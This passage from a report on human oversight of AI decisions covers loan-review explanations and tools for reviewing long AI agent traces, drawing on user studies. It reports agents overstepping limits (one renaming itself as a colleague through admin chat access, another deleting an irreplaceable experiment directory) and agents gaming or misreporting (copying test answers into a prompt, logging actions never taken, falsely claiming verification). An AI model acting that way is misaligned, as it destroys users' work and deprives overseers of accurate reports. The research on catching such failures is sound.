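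A larger experiment found that such interventions can make people reject good advice along with the bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from a law school entrance test and on how many beans were in a jar. Some people saw a disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that left them to work out the answer themselves. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. The disclaimer improved it, but only on the logic questions. Leaving people to work out the answer helped them keep their own correct answers on both tasks, but took significantly longer.

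For a bank, overturning correct decisions could cost more than the time spent pausing. Using the earlier figures for ordinary cases, a 30-second pause costs €2.50 and would pay for itself if it raised the share of errors caught by 2.5 percentage points. If the pause also led officers to overturn an extra 1% of correct decisions, it would cost another €19 a case, as calculated earlier, and would have to raise the share of errors caught by 21.5 points.

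### Responding to the reviewer's trust

A system could instead intervene only when a reviewer seemed likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI. For each case, they decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

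The doctors were much more likely to accept the AI's diagnoses when they trusted it. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system respond to these ratings by giving reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

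These results are some of the most encouraging for adaptive explanations, though "up to" means they are the best across the tests. The system also responded to the reviewer's trust without any information about whether the AI was right in that case. If an officer with low trust were about to overturn the mistaken refusal, the system would give reasons to confirm it. If the AI is usually right, this improves decisions on average, but it makes it harder for reviewers to catch some of the errors they are there to find.

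Trust would also be difficult to measure at a bank. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably predict moments of high or low trust from people's behaviour alone, so the system depended on the ratings. Officers who had to rate their trust after every application would soon learn that a high rating led to more reading, and they might start giving moderate ratings to get through the queue.

Alternatively, the system can learn from experience which kind of help works. The same paper describes a system by Bhatt and colleagues that uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, records how well each works in similar situations, and increasingly chooses the most successful. It might learn that one officer does best with a counterfactual and another with the source documents. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep responding the same way to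 each kind of help, even though people's trust changes with use.

A bank would have a more basic problem, because the algorithm needs feedback on which decisions were right. The bank eventually finds out whether approved applicants repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could instead reward the algorithm for quick decisions or for agreement between the officer and the AI, which are easy to measure, but the algorithm would then learn to show whatever gets officers to accept the AI's decision.

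### Withholding detail from a tired reviewer

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a system that adjusts to the reader's mental state. In their model, the reader's sense of control over the decision rises or falls at a rate that depends on the amount of detail:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

*I* is the amount of detail, *μ₀* is the rate at which the sense of control recovers when there is no explanation, and *β* and *γ* set how quickly detail reduces it. The model adds random variation to represent changes in attention. If the sense of control falls to a threshold, the reader stops engaging with the AI. The threshold is lower for people with more working memory, so they can take more detail before they disengage.

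If *μ₀* is 0.08 per minute, *β* is 0.02 and *γ* is 0.01, the reader's sense of control grows by about 5% a minute on average at detail level 1. At level 2 it stays constant, and at level 3 it shrinks by about 7% a minute, losing half its value in ten minutes. The best policy in the model is to give detail while the reader's sense of control is high and they have not yet taken in much, and to withhold it once they are depleted. In simulations, this adaptive policy worked better than always giving the most or the least detail.

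The simulations involved no human participants. They also can't show that too much detail leads to worse decisions, because one of the model's formulas already makes decision quality rise and then fall as detail increases. The paper cites the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence for this pattern, but that experiment compared ways of presenting AI advice and did not test increasing amounts of detail.

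The policy also seems wrong for a reviewer. An officer at the end of a long shift would see the least detail just when they were most likely to miss something. The model's measure of decision quality depends on how much detail the reader gets, not on whether the AI is wrong in that case. If the bank could tell that an officer was exhausted, it would do better to give the case to a colleague or leave it until morning.

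### When the system hides its own errors

The main objection to adaptive explanations is that a system can hide its own errors if it chooses what the reviewer sees, even without being deceptive. The outdated register extract that led the system to refuse the loan would also make the case look routine, so nothing would prompt the system to show the officer the full report.

In an invented example, an AI wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. Its confidence is low for 30 of these refusals, and nothing signals a problem with the other 20. The system shows officers the full report for 25 of the 30 and 2 of the 20, and a summary for the rest. As in the earlier example, officers catch 60% of errors with the full report and 40% with the summary.

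| Errors caught | Summary for everyone | System chooses | System chooses and officers relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unsure (30 errors) | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| AI has no sign of a problem (20 errors) | 8 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Total | 20 | 25.4 | 20.8 |

The adaptive system helps if officers read every summary as carefully as before. The last column shows what happens if they start to treat a summary as a sign that the case is fine, and so catch only 20% of the errors in those cases. The total is then almost the same as with a summary for everyone, but officers catch far fewer of the errors that the AI can't detect itself, which are the ones the bank most needs a human reviewer to catch.

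We don't know whether officers would relax this much. McDonald and colleagues made a related criticism of layered notices. They said these notices can effectively hide information, because readers didn't seem to read further when the overview lacked the answer. An adaptive report could be worse, because its readers might assume that the system had already checked whether they needed more.

Every explanation is selective, including the static report, whose sixty lines someone had to choose. But the bank can examine a fixed selection once, before anyone uses it, and every officer then knows what the report always includes. With an adaptive report, an officer who sees no warning about old data can't tell whether the data are current or the system left the warning out.

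In the doctoral thesis *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) reports favourable feedback from users on prototypes that revealed explanations gradually, but warns that revealing too much could let users game a system. That risk is a fair reason to withhold the exact scoring formula from loan applicants, but a weaker reason to withhold details from the officer whose job is to check the result.

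The objection is much weaker if the system can only add to what the officer sees. It could open an extra item when a case looked doubtful, but never close or remove one. The officer could still make the mistake of relaxing when nothing extra opened, so the bank would need other safeguards.

### Fixed items, independent warnings and planted errors

The experiments above did not test the safeguards below, so the case for them rests on reasoning. The simplest is to show every officer a fixed set of items that the system can't change, such as the source and date of the largest debt. The layered notices worked when the answer was on the first screen, which partly supports this approach. But a fixed set can cover only the kinds of error the bank already knows about, and it has to be short for officers to keep reading it.

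The bank could also open further detail automatically when a separate check finds a problem. The check must not depend on the AI's score or confidence, and it should use different information where possible. A simple rule that compares document dates would catch the January extract. A second AI model that read only the same extract would find the same €13,000 of debt as the first.

Such a rule has to be selective. In the earlier example, reading the full report was worth the officer's time if the AI had more than an 8.75% chance of being wrong. Suppose the rule flags 80 of 1,000 refusals, and 12 of those 80 are wrong. That is 15%, so the officer should read the full report for each flagged refusal. If the bank loosens the rule so that it flags 300 refusals, of which 18 are wrong, the share falls to 6% and reading the full reports is no longer worth the officer's time.

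No rule will flag every error, so the bank should also open some full reports at random. In the earlier example, random opening left the bank only about €9 worse off per report opened than using the summary alone. Opening twenty a month would cost about €180 and might reveal kinds of error that no rule covers.

The bank could test the whole arrangement by adding applications with known mistakes to the officers' queues and recording what the officers opened and whether they caught the mistake. It would have to make sure that no planted decision reached a real applicant. It could compare how many errors officers caught when the system had opened extra detail and when it had not. To separate the effect of the detail from the difficulty of the case, it would have to override the system's choice at random in some of the planted cases.

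With 200 planted errors in each group, the bank could estimate the difference between the groups' catch rates to within about ten percentage points. If one application in 50 were planted, officers would have to review 20,000 applications in total. A large bank could do that, but a small one would have to pool its results with other banks or accept a rougher estimate.

The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Auditors who invent errors will tend to think of the same problems as the people who designed the explanation. Complaints from applicants are a better source, because applicants have information that neither the system nor the officer has, such as the fact that they finished paying for the car in March.

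## What changes when the decision is a long run of actions by an AI agent?

The loan officer in the earlier examples reviews one score, which a model calculated from a handful of inputs. An AI agent makes many decisions in a row, sometimes for hours. It plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser, looks at the results and chooses its next action. The person overseeing it usually gets a trace, a record of the agent's plan, reasoning and actions.

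Suppose the bank replaced its scoring system with an agent that collects the applicant's documents, adds up the debts, applies the bank's rules and recommends a decision. At step 25 of 140, the live credit register doesn't respond, so the agent uses a saved extract from January. Even if it carried out every other step correctly, it could wrongly recommend a refusal. An officer who spent ten seconds on each step would need 23 minutes to read the trace, which would cost about €117. They would read past the mistake after four minutes, long before they could tell that it mattered.

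Better-organised traces have made people faster and less tired, but there is little evidence so far that they help people catch more of an agent's mistakes.

### Early mistakes and ordinary endings

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator access to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who opened the trace near the end would have seen an agent sensibly waiting for an answer.

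The same researchers had a language model, Claude, analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake behind the failure typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared in the trace before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures depend on Claude's reading of the traces, but human annotators have found a similar delay. In the 1,140 failed runs of *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the decisive mistake came a median of 48 recorded steps before the end.

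Mistakes also tend to come in bursts. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs. On software tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. If each step depended only on the one before, an average burst would last 1 ÷ (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps. The steps after that look correct again, but the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a reasonable step based on a false belief could count as correct.

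Agents that made a mistake went on to fail the task 69.5% of the time, but the final step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. A reviewer who checks the last few steps, or a few at random, will therefore often see nothing wrong.

Even reviewers who read everything can still disagree about where an agent went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three computer science students trained in the task agreed only moderately on which steps of long traces were wrong. Their kappa was 0.538, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rahman's annotators, who had to identify only the first mistake, agreed more, at 0.73.

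An agent may also have done harm before anyone reviews its work. In one of Rahman's runs, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The automatic check still scored the task as solved. A loan officer can overturn a recommendation, but can't recall a refusal the agent has already emailed to the applicant.

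People who work with agents daily don't try to read everything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, though tests can miss problems like the deleted experiment.

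### Ten wrong results in twelve attempts

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people review traces. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and edit files. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents.

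Magentic-UI's trace is already a kind of expandable explanation. It lists the steps of the plan and the actions within each step. Users can collapse a step to a short summary or click icons beside the actions to open screenshots. A summary of the final answer appears at the end.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people are likely to do other work while an agent is busy. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. They still got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, and in five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers.

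The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The one failed pizza order had a different cause. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A reviewer who reads only the log can't catch this kind of error, because the log is wrong.

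Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that collapsing the steps did any harm, but it does show that people can miss a made-up price even when all the detail is available.

### One task, summarised in two ways

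A designer can shorten a trace by summarising what the agent did or by going through the requirements for a correct answer. The aquarium task shows the difference. A family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old plans four visits.

In this example, the prices are invented. A daily ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, an annual pass costs $100 for an adult and $70 for the five-year-old, and the two-year-old goes free. The family would save:

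4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − (2 × 100 + 70) = $170

The agent can't find the five-year-old's ticket price and estimates it at $20, so it answers $130. A process summary might read:

> The agent opened the aquarium's website, looked up ticket and pass prices, calculated the cost of four visits, and subtracted the cost of the passes.

A requirement summary of the same run might look like this:

| Requirement | Status |
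|---|---|
| Daily ticket price for adults | Found: $40 |
| Daily ticket price for a five-year-old | Not found: the agent used $20 |
| Annual pass prices | Found: $100 and $70 |
| Four visits | Included |

Below the table, it would list assumptions, such as that the family lives outside Washington state and won't bring guests.

The process summary describes a sensible way to do the task, and it would read the same if the agent had found the right price. It leaves out how the agent carried out the step where it made the mistake. A longer summary could mention the estimate, but someone would first have to recognise that this detail mattered more than the dozens of others. By contrast, the list of requirements gives the price its own line.

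A step the agent skipped is easier to spot in a process summary. In the second study, one task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the flowchart had no step for checking whether the people recommending the hikes had children, and correctly rejected the answer.

Requirement summaries can mislead reviewers when whoever fills in the status column gets it wrong. If the agent had recorded the $20 as a price it had found, the summary would have shown the requirement as met.

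### Flowchart, citations or specification

The second study compared three types of summary, which the researchers made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation version was a short text that justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The specification listed requirements and assumptions, each linked to screenshots. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

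Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished answers with each design, two of them wrong.

| Summary | Errors found in wrong answers | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

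Participants did best with the specification but also took longest. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, and this extra reading may have contributed to the better results. Some found the list of requirements too detached from what the agent had done.

The researchers tested each design on a different set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to check. They also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks. The figures are a reason to test the specification properly, which the third study did.

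Participants' comments support the account of the aquarium task. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Others were reassured by seeing evidence, even when it didn't support the answer.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on one took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The comparison interface had the same trace and screenshots, but not the list or highlighting.

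Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the difference is:

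(229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 = −0.67

Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so Hedges' *g* multiplies it by a correction just below 1, here about 0.97, which gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The 95% confidence interval for the 41-second saving includes zero, and the figure covers only the errors that participants found. Across all answers, they saved about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

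Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new interface (*g* = 0.18), because participants accepted more of the right answers. The reported averages imply that they rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, but caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with both.

Their confidence changed more. They rated it from 1 to 7 after each answer:

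| Average confidence | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The increase in the last row is large (*g* = 0.85), but it is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and the lower end of its confidence interval is about zero. People using the ordinary trace were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, while people using the new interface were about equally sure of both. If a bank sent cases to a second officer whenever the first felt unsure, the new interface could make that safeguard much less useful.

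The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Two of the four wrong answers left something out. In one, the agent reported that no film met the user's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. In the other, it named one member of Apple's board when three fitted the description. Everything in such an answer can look well supported, so a reviewer may not notice that something is missing. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

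The new interface may be more useful than it appeared in the experiment. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the two versions. People would probably put in less effort at work, and the list of assumptions and the ticks might then matter more.

### Looking things up and knowing what to look for

Two other systems reorganise traces without adding much information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's trace into an activity feed, a timeline, its files and its commands. Eight participants used AgentGUI to review one run and the agent's ordinary dashboard to review another. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

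With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, so the layout probably made the difference. Similarly, in the maths experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a clearer display of the steps made errors easier to locate.

But AgentGUI's participants knew what to look for from the questions and where to find it from the instructions. In one of the runs, the agent had to write a prompt to help a model answer medical questions. It broke its instructions by copying the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. A reviewer would have to notice this without being asked about it, and the study didn't test whether people would.

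*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for researchers who leave an agent to investigate a topic and come back to the results. It addresses the problem that reviewers may not know what to ask. Suh and colleagues point out that follow-up questions are useful when people know what they want to retrieve, but a reviewer first has to discover what deserves attention. One researcher they interviewed had discovered only by accident that an agent had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000.

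Atlas displays a run as a tree that starts from the research goal. Its branches show which options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. In the experiment, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on their own topics, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses and other items. A typical run had 22 postponed options and six ruled out.

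Both interfaces held the full transcript, including the abandoned options, but participants often struggled to find those options in the chat. On a seven-point scale, their median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 3.8 with the chat and 6.0 with Atlas. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 12.0 with the chat and 8.8 with Atlas. However, three of the 14 participants found it easier to keep their place in the chat.

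Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these self-ratings don't establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate. The most encouraging sign comes from one of six participants who used it for about a week afterwards. This participant had gathered from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the data. But most of the six stayed in the chat and didn't discover Atlas's other ways of arranging the results on their own.

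The three experiments measured different things:

| Study | Speed | What people reported | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 233 seconds per answer, down to 221 | More confidence | 13 of 24 with each interface |
| AgentGUI | 145 seconds per question, down to 90 | Less mental demand, effort and frustration | Not measured |
| Atlas | Same time limit for both | Less workload, clearer decisions | Not measured |

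Only one of these studies counted errors, and it found no improvement. With 24 wrong answers per interface, it could have missed a substantial improvement. The gains in speed and comfort are worth having, but a bank shouldn't assume that its officers will use the time they save to catch more mistakes.

### What the first layer of a trace should contain

The studies suggest what to put in front of a reviewer before they open the trace, although nobody has tested this particular version. For the loan agent, the first layer could be:

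> The agent recommends refusing the application, which scored 41 against a pass mark of 50. The live credit register did not respond, so the agent used an extract from January and has not confirmed the applicant's current debts. It assumed that the applicant still owes €9,000 on a car loan. Without that loan, the score would be 59. The agent did not open the bank statement on file, which is newer than the extract. It considered asking the applicant for an up-to-date list of debts but did not do so. It has taken no actions that cannot be undone, and the refusal letter is waiting for the officer's approval.

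The first layer should include only assumptions that could change the decision, as with the outdated items in the expandable report. The other assumptions can stay in the trace.

The agent can't check some assumptions. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington state when it looked up aquarium prices, but that they lived in the state when it looked up prices for a children's museum. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, while the museum's showed all its prices on one page. In both cases the agent took the easier path. Only the user knows where they live, so the agent has to show the assumption where they will see it.

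Settling important choices before the run would be better still. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer building a website for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary coding agent might write a long plan in which reviewers can see who wrote each paper, but authors can't see who reviewed it. The programmer could easily approve this plan without realising there was a choice to make.

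The Aporia system asks yes-or-no questions about such choices and keeps the answers in an editable list. In a study of 14 programmers, participants understood the finished code more accurately with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. The bank could similarly set a maximum age for register extracts in advance, which would have made the agent stop at step 25.

A simple program, separate from the agent, can produce the line about the unopened bank statement by comparing the documents in the applicant's file with those the agent opened. The open web has no complete list of sources, so for web searches the first layer can only say where the agent searched and what it failed to find. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs conveyed unjustified confidence.

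Claims that the agent has checked something need similar care. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a report that gave the correct title of an essay but wrongly stated that the agent had independently verified every condition in the question. The bank's software should therefore show a requirement as met only if it can link to the step where the agent checked it, so that the officer can judge whether the check was adequate.

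A list of every option the agent abandoned would be too long, since the average in the Atlas study was 28. The abandoned option of asking the applicant about their debts belongs in the first layer because the answer could have reversed the refusal. An officer who disagrees with the agent's choice not to ask can also ask the applicant immediately.

A second AI model could read the whole trace and look for evidence the agent ignored. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges could catch many of the failures they studied. But when Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best results were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. A much smaller model they trained for this task did better, and newer general models may too. For now, a warning from such a model is a good reason to open the trace at the step it names, but the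 lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the run was sound.
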